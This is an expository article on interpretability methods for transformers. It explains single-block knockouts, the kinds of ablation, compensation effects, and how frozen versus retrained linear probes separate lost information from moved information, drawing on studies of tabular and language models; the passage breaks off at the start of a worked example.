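# Single-block knockouts in transformers, and what frozen and retrained probes reveal about them

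## Blocks, activations and linear probes

A transformer is a neural network made of a stack of similar units, or blocks. Each block takes in a set of vectors, changes them and passes them to the next block. Most large language models are transformers, and so are several recent models that make predictions from tables of data. Researchers use knockouts to learn what a particular block contributes. They remove the block from the trained network, leave all the other weights unchanged, and measure how much worse the network performs.

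A large drop in performance after a block is removed has at least two possible explanations. The block may have supplied information that the rest of the network cannot get elsewhere, or the information may still be there, but in vectors whose direction, scale or offset no longer suits the weights of the later blocks. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases. Researchers can try to do so with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a known quantity from a network's internal vectors. They compare a probe fitted to the intact network and left unchanged with one fitted again after the removal. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) removed blocks from three models for tabular data and made this comparison in two of them.

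### The residual stream

Activations are the numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. In a transformer, they form one vector per token (a unit of input, such as a piece of a word or a cell of a table). A block processes these vectors in two steps. First, attention gives each vector a weighted combination of information from the others. Then a small feed-forward network, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms each vector separately.

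The result does not replace the block's input. The network adds the two together:

$$h_k = h_{k-1} + F_k(h_{k-1})$$

Here $h_{k-1}$ stands for the vectors that arrive at block $k$, and $F_k$ for everything the block computes from them. Inside the block the addition happens twice, once after attention and once after the MLP. With $A$ for attention and $M$ for the MLP, $F_k(h) = A(h) + M(h + A(h))$. (Real models also normalise the vectors at some point in each block, which the formula leaves out.)

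Biloš and colleagues number blocks from 0, so the input to a stack of 12 blocks is $h_{-1}$ and its output is

$$h_{11} = h_{-1} + F_0(h_{-1}) + F_1(h_0) + \dots + F_{11}(h_{10}).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analysed small transformers in terms of the residual stream, the running sum that every block reads from and adds to.

Suppose block 3 adds nothing, so that $F_3 = 0$. Then $h_3 = h_2$, and whatever blocks 0 to 2 added reaches block 4 unchanged. Because information can bypass a block in this way, removing one does not disconnect the earlier blocks from the later ones.

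A block can erase information from the residual stream by adding a vector that cancels part of it, and later blocks then no longer receive that part. Removing block 3 also changes the input to block 4, so what blocks 4 to 11 add to the stream changes even though their weights do not. The addition requires the input and output to have the same shape, so a step that compresses many vectors into one has no such bypass unless the designers build one in.

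### Fitting and scoring a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed taking the activations at each layer separately and fitting a linear classifier to them. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network: a probe takes a measurement and must not influence the thing it measures. For an activation vector $h$, the probe computes

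$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into one probability per class. Fitting means choosing $W$ and $b$ to make the probabilities of the correct classes as high as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

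A researcher runs the network on labelled examples, saves the activations at one layer, fits the probe on some of them and scores it on the rest. Scoring on separate examples matters because a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones, if the vectors have more dimensions than there are examples. The iris flower dataset in Biloš and colleagues' benchmark, for instance, leaves at most 120 rows for fitting, and the smallest of their three models has 192 dimensions, so a perfect score on those rows would not be evidence that the activations encode the labels.

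A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*), and it need not be linear. But *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives the usual worry about larger probes, which is that they may "learn the task" themselves, so that a high score reflects the probe's own computation. A linear probe has little capacity to do this, but it can detect only properties that are linearly decodable from the representations.

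Alain and Bengio illustrate how narrow this is with a picture of a lion, printed once as an image and once as a hex dump of the file. The dump contains more information, but only the image would help someone recognize a lion. By the data processing inequality, if $Y$ depends on $X$, and $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ carries no more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Later layers therefore never add information about the input. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier that also adds each layer's output to its input, the probe's error fell from 0.94 after the first such addition to 0.31 after the last, with a decrease at nearly every step. The error fell because the answer became easier for a linear classifier to extract. A probe therefore detects whether information is linearly readable, which is a stronger property than being present.

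A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. The lower reference point is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. On pc1, a dataset in the same benchmark, 93% of the rows belong to one class, so a probe that scores 0.93 may have extracted nothing from the activations. On a ten-class dataset with a baseline near 0.1, a score of 0.5 is a substantial result. The upper reference point is the model's own accuracy on the same data. A probe that comes close to it has recovered most of what the model gets out of its activations.

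The third comparison is with the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Even untrained layers can make a linear classifier more accurate. Alain and Bengio put probes into an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the random layers alone reduced test error from 8% to 2%. Without this control, a researcher may credit training with structure that comes from the architecture. Biloš and colleagues include this control in their protocol, but their tables have no scores for it.

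### Readable is not the same as used

A high probe score shows that a simple classifier can extract a quantity from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on auxiliary models for interpretability gives the example of a probe that predicts the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy. A language model probably doesn't use this count, which may be a by-product of other computations. To test whether a model uses a quantity, researchers can change the activations along the direction that the probe uses and check whether the model's output changes as expected. If the output stays the same, the model did not use the quantity, at least for that task.

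Conversely, changing the activations at a layer can strongly affect what the model does with a quantity even when a linear probe fails to find that quantity there. The model may use the quantity in a nonlinear form, or in a form spread over several layers. Because probe scores and the model's behaviour can disagree in either direction, an argument about what a network does with its activations needs evidence from both.

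### Three models that learn from a table

Biloš and colleagues study tabular in-context models. A user supplies a table of labelled rows, called context rows, such as patients with measurements and diagnoses, together with new unlabelled rows, called query rows. The model predicts labels for the query rows in a single pass. Its weights do not change, so whatever it learns about the table exists only in its activations.

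Such a model gets its ability from earlier training on a very large number of other tables, most or all of them synthetic. In the notation of Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, training minimises the average of

$$-\log q_\theta(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{train}})$$

over generated datasets. The model with weights $\theta$ sees a set of labelled rows $D_{\text{train}}$ and a new row $x_{\text{test}}$, and the loss is small when it gives the true label $y_{\text{test}}$ a high probability.

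*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced TabPFNv2, which treats each cell of a table as a token. Its blocks alternate between attention among the cells in a column and among the cells in a row.

TabICLv2 compresses each row of a table into one vector before it compares rows. A column embedder processes the table column by column, a row stage combines the features of each row, and 12 in-context blocks then work with the row vectors, which takes much less compute on long tables. Descriptions of the early stages differ. Biloš and colleagues assign the compression to the last block of the column embedder and say the labels enter just before the in-context blocks. Qu and colleagues, who built the model, assign the compression to the row stage and add each context row's label to all of its feature vectors before the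 column embedder runs. On their account, the embedder can already use the labels, which affects what is lost when part of it is removed.

Mitra (Zhang, Maddix and colleagues, 2025, *MITRA*), like TabPFNv2, attends across both rows and columns. It keeps each row's label in a separate slot and has no built-in information about column order. It was trained only on synthetic tables, generated partly from random causal models and partly from decision trees and related models. Two versions have been released, v1 and v1.1.

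The sizes and accuracies below are those that Biloš and colleagues report for the classification models, with v1 standing for Mitra.

| Model | Parameters | Stack | Vector width | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 7.24 million | 12 blocks | 192 | 0.854 |
| TabICLv2 | 27.55 million | 3 column-embedding, 3 row and 12 in-context blocks | 128, then 512 | 0.864 |
| Mitra | 75.67 million | 12 blocks | 512 | 0.860 |

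The accuracies are means over 49 classification datasets: 42 from the public repository OpenML, three from the software library scikit-learn, and four synthetic. All are small, with 150 to 2,000 rows, 4 to 256 features and 2 to 10 classes. For the real datasets, 80% of the rows serve as context and 20% as queries. One of the synthetic datasets has random labels, so it contains nothing to learn. The majority baseline averages 0.499 across all datasets, 0.684 on the 24 with two classes and 0.289 on the 19 with four or more.

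### What the probes find in the intact models

The probe scores differ considerably between models even before any block is removed. In TabPFNv2, the mean accuracy is 0.394 on the input, 0.307 after block 0 and 0.467 after block 8. It rises to 0.780 after block 9 and 0.798 after block 10, then falls to 0.602 after block 11, the last block. When Biloš and colleagues refitted the probes with penalties on large weights that varied by a factor of 10,000, the increase at block 9 stayed between 0.29 and 0.32.

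TabICLv2 has no such jump: a probe scores 0.812 on the vectors that enter the in-context blocks and 0.859 on those that leave the last one, almost the model's own accuracy. Biloš and colleagues group Mitra with TabPFNv2 as models whose readable structure appears late and suddenly, but their figures for v1 look more like a gradual climb, from 0.576 at layer 1 to 0.771 at layer 8 and 0.777 at layer 9.

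Nearly all of TabPFNv2's probe scores before block 9 lie below the majority baseline, some by almost 0.2, and heavier penalties barely raise the lowest ones. This is odd, because a probe that found nothing useful should still do better by predicting the common classes. The likely cause is the choice of rows used to fit and score the probe. The paper's main text describes fitting it on context rows and scoring it on query rows, while the appendix describes scoring it on held-out context rows. Only context rows enter the model with their labels attached, so a probe fitted on them may learn to read those labels, which does not help on query rows. That would explain scores below the baseline, though Biloš and colleagues do not test it.

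Probes also miss class information at the last layer. TabPFNv2's own output stage reaches 0.854 using the final vectors of the query rows, so those vectors must contain the class information. A new linear classifier on the final vectors, fitted on context rows, reached only 0.582 on the 42 datasets where the comparison was possible. Adding a hidden layer as wide as the one in the model's own output stage raised this to 0.598. A low probe score in this model is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, even when the model is intact.

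## Removing one block, and what the drop in performance shows

A knockout experiment starts by running the intact model on examples with known answers. The researcher then disables one block, runs the same examples again and records how far the score, usually accuracy, has fallen. They restore that block and repeat the test with the next one. Testing a 32-block model on 1,000 examples takes 1,000 runs with the model intact and 32,000 with a block disabled, and it produces 32 drops, one for each block. A block is critical if disabling it causes a far larger drop than disabling the others.

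Raw drops are hard to compare between tests, because guessing scores 50% on one test and 10% on another. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, rescale them:

$$R_k = 1 - \frac{\max(\mathrm{acc}_{-k} - r,\ 0)}{\max(\mathrm{acc} - r,\ 0)}$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}$ is the intact model's accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_{-k}$ its accuracy without block $k$, and $r$ the accuracy of random guessing. On a test with four options ($r = 0.25$), a model that falls from 0.65 to 0.45 gets $R_k = 0.5$, since it has lost half its advantage over guessing. A score of 1 means the model does no better than chance without the block, and a negative score means removing the block improves its accuracy.

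### What each kind of knockout leaves in the stream

Researchers use "knockout", "ablation" and "layer removal" for several different operations. Papers on language models usually call a block a layer. In the table, $h$ is the vector that reaches block $k$, and $h'$ is the vector that reaches it on another input. $\bar F_k$ is what the block adds, averaged over a set of reference inputs, and $U$ is attention with equal weights.

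| Operation | Stream after block $k$ |
|---|---|
| None (intact block) | $h + A(h) + M(h + A(h))$ |
| Skip the block | $h$ |
| Zero the MLP | $h + A(h)$ |
| Zero the attention | $h + M(h)$ |
| Substitute a mean | $h + \bar F_k$ |
| Substitute another input's value | $h + F_k(h')$ |
| Force uniform attention | $h + U(h) + M(h + U(h))$ |

There are two common ways to skip a block. Biloš and colleagues replaced the block in Mitra with a function that returns its input. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all the weights of a block's attention and MLP to zero. The paper describes the output as a normalised copy of the input, but the Llama and Qwen models it studies normalise only the copy of the residual stream that attention and the MLP read. A block with zero weights should therefore leave the residual stream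 unchanged, which makes the two methods equivalent.

Zeroing the attention also changes what the MLP adds, because the MLP now receives $h$ instead of $h + A(h)$. So the drops from zeroing the attention and the MLP separately need not add up to the drop from skipping the whole block.

The substitutions are gentler. A block's contribution has a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies:

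$$F_k(h) = \bar F_k + \left[F_k(h) - \bar F_k\right]$$

Skipping the block removes both parts, while substituting the mean removes only the part in brackets. Substituting the value from another input (resample ablation) replaces the part in brackets with that input's version, so later blocks receive specific but misleading information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) calls both substitutions more principled than substituting zeros, because they keep activations closer to their usual range and delete only the information that varies between inputs.

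Uniform attention keeps the block running, including its MLP, but makes the attention weights independent of what the tokens contain. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses uniform attention in a language model, where token $i$, counting from 0, attends to itself and to each earlier token with weight $1/(i+1)$. In TabICLv2's in-context blocks, every query row would receive the same plain average of the context rows, regardless of which ones it resembles. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* calls this operation mean ablation, although it differs from substituting a mean output, so it is safer to go by a paper's formula than by the name it uses.

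### Language models: the drop depends on the task and on the scoring

Nepal and colleagues skipped one block at a time in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested four variants of each model: the base model, a version tuned to follow instructions, a version trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, and a version trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured performance on 1,000 school math problems from GSM8K, the 500 harder problems of MATH500, and 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA.

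Removing block 23 from Qwen, or block 15 or 18 from Llama, reduced accuracy on mathematics by 60 to 80% from the baseline. These blocks caused the largest drops in all four variants and at all five difficulty levels of MATH500. On TriviaQA, no block stood out, and the largest drops were between 10 and 30%. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes a few specialised layers for mathematical reasoning, and that later training refines the model without changing which layers these are.

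Zeroing the attention and the MLP of each critical block separately showed that both contributed to the drop in performance in Qwen's block 23 and Llama's block 15. In Llama's block 18, zeroing the MLP lowered performance about as much as skipping the whole block, and zeroing the attention had very little effect.

The sample answers suggest that "mathematical reasoning" is too broad a description of what the blocks contribute. One problem asks how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Qwen without block 23 wrote a fluent solution and correctly reached 120/0.4, but evaluated it as 2,400 instead of 300. Llama without block 15 evaluated 20/8 as 4. Both models used a sound method but made an arithmetic error. One example per model is weak evidence, but if these are typical, the blocks matter more for calculation than for reasoning in general.

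Length may also explain part of the contrast with TriviaQA. A worked solution gives errors many more chances to spoil the result than a short factual answer does. If a knockout added a 1% chance of a fatal slip at each token, a 200-token solution would survive 13% of the time and a 5-token answer 95% of the time. The gap between the two tasks could then arise without any specialised blocks for mathematics. (This wouldn't explain why the damage peaks at the same blocks every time.)

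The drop in performance depends on the form of the answer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed blocks from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. When they compared the probabilities the model gave each answer option, only the removal of the earliest blocks did much harm. When they let the model write out its answer, removing middle and late blocks also lowered scores substantially. The model and benchmark were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the questions were asked and scored.

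The other tests by Song and colleagues fit this pattern. On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, the most damaging single-block removal lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 0.06. On GSM8K, where the same model had to write out its working, the most damaging removals lowered accuracy by 0.6 or more. On a key-value lookup task, only the first few blocks mattered, with drops of up to 0.8. Song and colleagues conclude overall that reasoning relies on the deeper blocks, but on GSM8K they found that Llama-3.1-8B was most sensitive to removing early and middle blocks.

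Hinostroza and colleagues also found that the effect of removing a block depended on the task in OLMo and Mistral, two other open language models. Removing block 14 from OLMo lowered its performance by about 41% on MathInstruct, a dataset of mathematics problems, and by about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a dataset of programming tasks. Removing block 23 from Mistral raised its accuracy by about 25% on MathInstruct and lowered it by about 6% on CodeAlpaca. So describing a block as "critical" is incomplete without naming the task and the measure.

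### Why the size of a block's change is a poor substitute

Knockouts are slow, and many researchers estimate a block's importance from how much it changes the stream. The usual score is one minus the cosine similarity between the block's input and output,

$$S_k = 1 - \frac{h_{k-1} \cdot h_k}{\lVert h_{k-1} \rVert\, \lVert h_k \rVert},$$

averaged over tokens and examples. It is 0 if the block leaves the direction of the vector unchanged. A single pass through the examples gives the score for every block at once. Hinostroza and colleagues used both methods to choose which quarter of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prune. The cosine score took about 9 minutes on average, and measuring the actual drops took 4.6 hours.

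But the cosine score can completely fail to identify an important block. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that for any dataset of distinct inputs and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a transformer with perfect accuracy whose lowest-scoring block has a score of only $\epsilon$, yet removing that block reduces accuracy to zero. Their construction relies on what they call a snowball effect, in which later blocks amplify a small change. Suppose that the stream is $(10, 0)$ and a block changes it to $(10, 0.1)$. The cosine score is about 0.00005. If a later block multiplies the second coordinate by 1,000 and the answer depends on that coordinate, the small change can determine the answer. The other blocks can get high scores by making large changes in coordinates that don't affect the answer.

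A constructed transformer shows only that the failure is possible, so Hinostroza and colleagues also compared the cosine score with measured changes in accuracy in three trained models on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two blocks, which are obvious outliers. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. It is negative because removing blocks with higher scores tended to lower accuracy more. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation that the score accounts for, which is about 21%, 5% and 2%. OLMo's block 16 has a very low cosine score, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average.

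Nepal and colleagues used a different measure of change that agreed better with their knockout results. They grouped the tokens of a long prompt into clusters at each depth and compared these with the clusters after the first block. On mathematics, the clusters changed most between blocks 20 and 25 in Qwen and between blocks 13 and 18 in Llama, where the critical blocks are. However, the comparison used only one prompt per task, and Nepal and colleagues call it exploratory. The measured drop in performance is still the better guide to what the model loses when a block is removed, although it does not explain the loss.

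### Large drops and unfamiliar inputs

Qwen's arithmetic could collapse without block 23 even if block 23 does none of the arithmetic. During training, block 24 always received $h_{22} + F_{23}(h_{22})$, but after the knockout it receives only $h_{22}$. Block 24 may fail only because its weights were never fitted to vectors like this one, even if the vector still contains everything needed for the answer.

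*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that, across a wide range of interventions, the altered activations often diverge from those the network produces naturally. They can also trigger hidden circuits, which are pathways the network does not normally use. When that happens, the network's behaviour after the intervention may reveal little about how the intact network works.

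A block that only adds the same large vector $c$ to every input carries no information about the input, but skipping it could still ruin the model, because the later weights were fitted to a stream shifted by $c$. Replacing its output with the mean output would do no harm, since the mean is $c$. If skipping a block hurts performance far more than substituting its mean output, much of the damage comes from losing a constant offset.

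Zero can also be a misleading value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judge statements as true or false. They paired each statement with a version that differs in one attribute and has the opposite answer. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carry a little over half of the effect on the verdict. If a neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$ the contrast. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then gives a dose of

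$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

$\lambda$ is 1 for the intact model, 0 for a neuron with no information about the answer, and −1 for a neuron with the partner's value.

Suppose that a neuron's activation is 6 for the true statement and 4 for the false one. The midpoint is then $m = 5$, and for the true statement $\Delta = -2$. Setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -5$, which pushes it towards "false" five times as hard as a false statement would. Setting it to 5 would remove the signal. Ahmad and colleagues found that substituting the dataset mean is neutral on average but not for each pair, because when a pair's two activations are close together, even a slight offset from their midpoint makes $\lambda$ large in magnitude.

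A block may matter only through its effect on later blocks. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a component's total effect from its direct effect. The total effect, which a knockout measures, is the change in the output when every later part of the network can react to the component's removal. The direct effect is the change when all the other components keep the outputs they had in the intact run. In Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, ablations in the early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. What those layers write doesn't favour the right answer until later blocks have processed it. A large drop from removing an early block can therefore reflect a computation spread over much of the network.

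A large drop still shows that the rest of the network, with its present weights, depends on something the block adds. Qwen without block 23 still writes fluently and answers most of the factual questions it could answer before, which would be surprising if the later blocks couldn't use their inputs. This makes the off-distribution explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since arithmetic may simply be more sensitive to small distortions. By contrast, when Nepal and colleagues removed an early block (block 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two from Llama), the models could no longer produce coherent text. Unusable inputs would explain this general breakdown, but so would the loss of information that every task needs.

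Mitra's first block presents the same difficulty. Biloš and colleagues skipped each of Mitra's 12 blocks in turn on their 49 datasets, with 300 context rows and 200 query rows per dataset. The table gives the mean loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| | Mitra v1 | Mitra v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First block skipped | 15.8 | 41.1 |
| Next most damaging block skipped | at most 2 | 19.6 |
| Datasets on which the first block was the most damaging | 31 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

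The two versions have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy when intact (0.827 and 0.825 on the 45 datasets where Biloš and colleagues probed them), but they were trained on different mixtures of synthetic tables. The drop from removing the first block differs between them by 25 points. The size of the drop therefore depends on how much training has made the other blocks rely on the removed one, not on the block's design or how well the model performs the task.

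Biloš and colleagues suggest that v1.1 puts more class structure into the early representation than v1 does, and that this is why removing the first block hurts its performance. Their probe scores do not fit this explanation well. After the first block, a linear probe scores 0.430 in v1.1 and 0.576 in v1, and v1.1 is still behind after the second block (0.519 against 0.681). If v1.1 does put more class structure into its first block, the structure is not in a form that a linear probe detects.

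They also propose that Mitra's first block establishes a coordinate frame for the rest of the network, as they believe the first block of TabPFNv2 does. This would explain how removing the block could cause a large drop in performance without any loss of information. But they did not fit probes to Mitra after the knockouts, so their proposal for this model is based on an analogy with the other two models.

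### Small drops, redundancy and self-repair

A small drop in performance may not mean that the block is unimportant. The main evidence for this is that, in some cases, later components make up for the block's removal.

McGrath and colleagues looked for such compensation in Chinchilla 7B with 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a given athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer (the attention half of a block) with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later component contributed to the logit of the model's top answer, the score that softmax turns into a probability. In most layers, the total effect of the knockout on this logit was smaller than the direct effect, which is the layer's own contribution to the logit. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on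 it.

Later components compensated for the missing layer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than in the intact model. They named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly contributes 10 units would therefore appear to contribute only about 3 in a knockout.

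A toy model from the same paper shows how a knockout could miss a component. Let the output be $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the input and normally $x = u$. Suppose that $f = 0$ whenever $x = u$, and $f = u$ otherwise. In the intact model, $x$ supplies the whole output. If we set $x$ to 0, $f$ supplies it instead, so $y$ is still $u$ and the measured drop is zero.

Earlier researchers had suspected that compensation comes from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network and so encourages it to develop backups. But Chinchilla 7B compensates despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would make robustness useful, but they did not test this.

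*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, questions whether there are backups at all. It found that in five of seven families of language models, each block partly reverses what the previous block has just added. The contributions of neighbouring blocks had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 over roughly 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, with no knockout. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one block's contribution, the next block adjusted its correction. If a block is removed from such a model, the next block has much less to correct, so the net change is smaller than the removed block's own contribution, and no dormant part has to take over. The pattern is absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it can't be the whole explanation for compensation in transformers.

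Ahmad and colleagues make a similar argument with a finer test. They varied the core's signal in steps and measured the contribution $E$ of individual later neurons and directions to the correct verdict. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should stay flat at first and then rise. A component that always opposes the core should follow a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

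with a negative slope $\gamma$. Of the 81 later components they could test, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so they worked against the core, and in the other 16 it was positive. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses between them fairly well. On this account, what looks like repair is the release of an opposing force that was there all along.

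The evidence covers one task (true-or-false judgements read at a single token) and a previously studied circuit in GPT-2 Small. In that circuit, seven of ten attention heads followed the line, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues also selected the 81 components because their weights were linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions need not hold elsewhere. Still, the distinction affects how to interpret a small drop. If a backup takes over, another block can do the removed block's job. If a component's opposing output shrinks, the removed block's contribution was already partly cancelled in the intact model. In that case, the small drop correctly measures what the model loses but understates what the block was adding.

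Blocks can also be redundant without reacting to each other, because several do similar work. Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six tabular models and found considerable overlap between blocks at different depths. They then trained a model that applies a single block repeatedly, and it performed about as well as a model with six separate blocks while using 20% of the parameters. If one set of weights can do the work of six, it isn't surprising that removing one of six blocks often does little harm. But TabPFN 2.5, a successor to TabPFNv2, typically did not recover from the loss of an early block.

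### Disabling blocks together in TabICLv2

Disabling several blocks at once can help distinguish a redundant block from an unimportant one. If neither of two blocks does anything useful, removing both should not reduce performance. But if each can stand in for the other, performance will drop only slightly when either is removed and much more when both are. Hinostroza and colleagues observed this kind of dependence when they pruned language models step by step and found that removing one block could raise or lower the importance of another.

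Biloš and colleagues ran such a test on the 12 in-context blocks of TabICLv2. Uniform attention in the first block alone cost 2.3 points of mean accuracy, and in the last block alone 0.2. They did not test the other ten blocks singly, but they did test every pair of neighbours, and the worst pair (the first two blocks) cost 3.9. Larger groups cost more:

| Blocks with uniform attention | Mean accuracy | Drop in points |
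|---|---|---|
| None | 0.862 | – |
| First 3 | 0.810 | 5.2 |
| Last 3 | 0.804 | 5.8 |
| First 6 | 0.789 | 7.3 |
| Last 6 | 0.737 | 12.5 |
| All 12 | 0.572 | 29.0 |

If the two halves of the stack contributed independently, disabling attention in both should reduce performance by about 7.3 + 12.5 = 19.8 points. The actual drop was 29.0 points, which suggests that either half can partly compensate for the other. On an artificial dataset in which the sign of one feature determines the label, disabling attention in all 12 blocks reduced accuracy from 0.993 to 0.533, close to chance for two classes. TabPFNv2 is much less redundant, since making attention uniform in block 9 alone reduced its accuracy from 0.874 to 0.488.

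The MLP knockouts in TabICLv2 also show that an average can hide a block's importance on a particular dataset. Removing any single MLP lowered performance by at most 2.0 points on average. The most damaging removal was in block 8, where the median drop over the 49 datasets was only 0.3 points, but the drop on one dataset was 29.9 points.

The off-distribution problem is worse for joint knockouts than for single ones. Each block with uniform attention passes on a slightly unusual stream, and after twelve such blocks the stream may be very far from anything the output stage was trained on. Part of the extra 9 points could come from this accumulation rather than from redundancy. Repeating the test with other operations, such as replacing each block's attention output with a mean, would help separate the two effects.

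When attention is uniform everywhere, the score falls to 0.572, but the class information still reaches the first in-context block. Uniform attention cannot change the vectors that enter that block, and a linear probe on those vectors scored 0.812. Researchers fit the probe anew to each table's labels, whereas the model's output stage has fixed weights and depends on attention to relate each query row to the labelled rows. Without that attention, the model probably can't use the class information it still receives.

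## Frozen and retrained probes defined, with a worked example

To check whether a knockout removed information or only changed its form, a researcher can apply the intact model's probe to the altered activations or fit a new probe to them.

Write $h$ for the activations that the intact model computes at some layer, and $\tilde h$ for the activations at the same layer, on the same input, after the knockout. The researcher splits the labelled examples into a fitting set and a test set and obtains three scores:

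| Score | Activations used to fit the probe | Activations used to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | $h$ on the fitting set | $h$ on the test set |
| Frozen | $h$ on the fitting set | $\tilde h$ on the test set |
| Retrained | $\tilde h$ on the fitting set | $\tilde h$ on the test set |

The clean and frozen scores come from the same classifier, with the same weights $W$ and offsets $b$, applied to different vectors. The retrained probe has the same form and fitting procedure, but its $W$ and $b$ are new. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, call it a refit probe and use it to follow a language model's representations across training checkpoints.

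An experiment can use more than one frozen probe. A table of wines and a table of loans have different classes, so Biloš and colleagues fit a separate probe for each dataset, layer and random seed. With 49 datasets and ten seeds, that makes 490 clean probes per layer. They froze the probes at eight positions in TabPFNv2 (the input and the outputs of blocks 0, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 and 11) and applied them after knockouts of blocks 0, 5 and 9.

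Freezing a probe means fixing every step between the activations and the prediction. Many researchers standardise activations before fitting a probe by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) kept the original model's means and standard deviations when moving a probe to another model. Recalculating them on the new activations would have partly refitted the probe and hidden any shift common to all examples.

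### Splitting the drop in two

The retrained score divides the frozen probe's drop into two parts:

$$A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{frozen}} = (A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{retrained}}) + (A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{\text{frozen}})$$

Biloš and colleagues zeroed the last block of TabICLv2's column embedder and probed the vectors entering the in-context blocks. The clean score was 0.812, the retrained score 0.752 and the frozen score 0.555. Of the 25.7 points the frozen probe lost, 6.0 are the gap between the clean and retrained scores, and 19.7 are the gap between the retrained and frozen scores.

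A new probe can't recover the first part, so that information seems to be "lost". It does recover the second, so that information seems to have "moved" to other coordinates. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, draws a similar distinction when comparing language models before and after post-training. There, a probe fitted to a model measures whether the answer can be decoded from its activations, and a probe transferred between models measures whether both represent the answer in the same way.

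But the identity would hold if any other number replaced $A_{\text{retrained}}$, including the score of a badly fitted probe, so it doesn't justify calling one part "lost" and the other "moved". Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the difference between their frozen and refit scores does not decompose into rotation and information loss.

All three scores must also come from the same examples. When block 9 is removed from TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues report a drop of 32.9 points with frozen probes and 6.3 points with retrained ones. The 26.6-point difference is not a clear measure of how much "moved", because the frozen result averages 49 datasets with a clean score of 0.780, while the retrained result averages 11 datasets with a baseline of 0.907.

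Information theory gives "lost" a stricter sense. Let $H(y \mid h)$ be the uncertainty about the label $y$ that remains, on average, for an ideal decoder that receives $h$. The information lost in the knockout is then

$$H(y \mid \tilde h) - H(y \mid h).$$

Ravulapalli and Chadha use this kind of difference to compare a language model's final state with its output scores. Their difference is never negative, by the data processing inequality, because the model computes the scores from the state. This guarantee doesn't hold for a knockout, because the altered activations are not a function of the clean ones. The difference can be negative if the removed block erased some of the information about the label. In practice nobody has an ideal decoder, and a linear probe can perform far worse than one.

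### Four ways to break a probe

A small example shows how the scores behave. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $n$ be noise, also $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and independent of $y$. The clean activations are

$$h = (2y,\ n).$$

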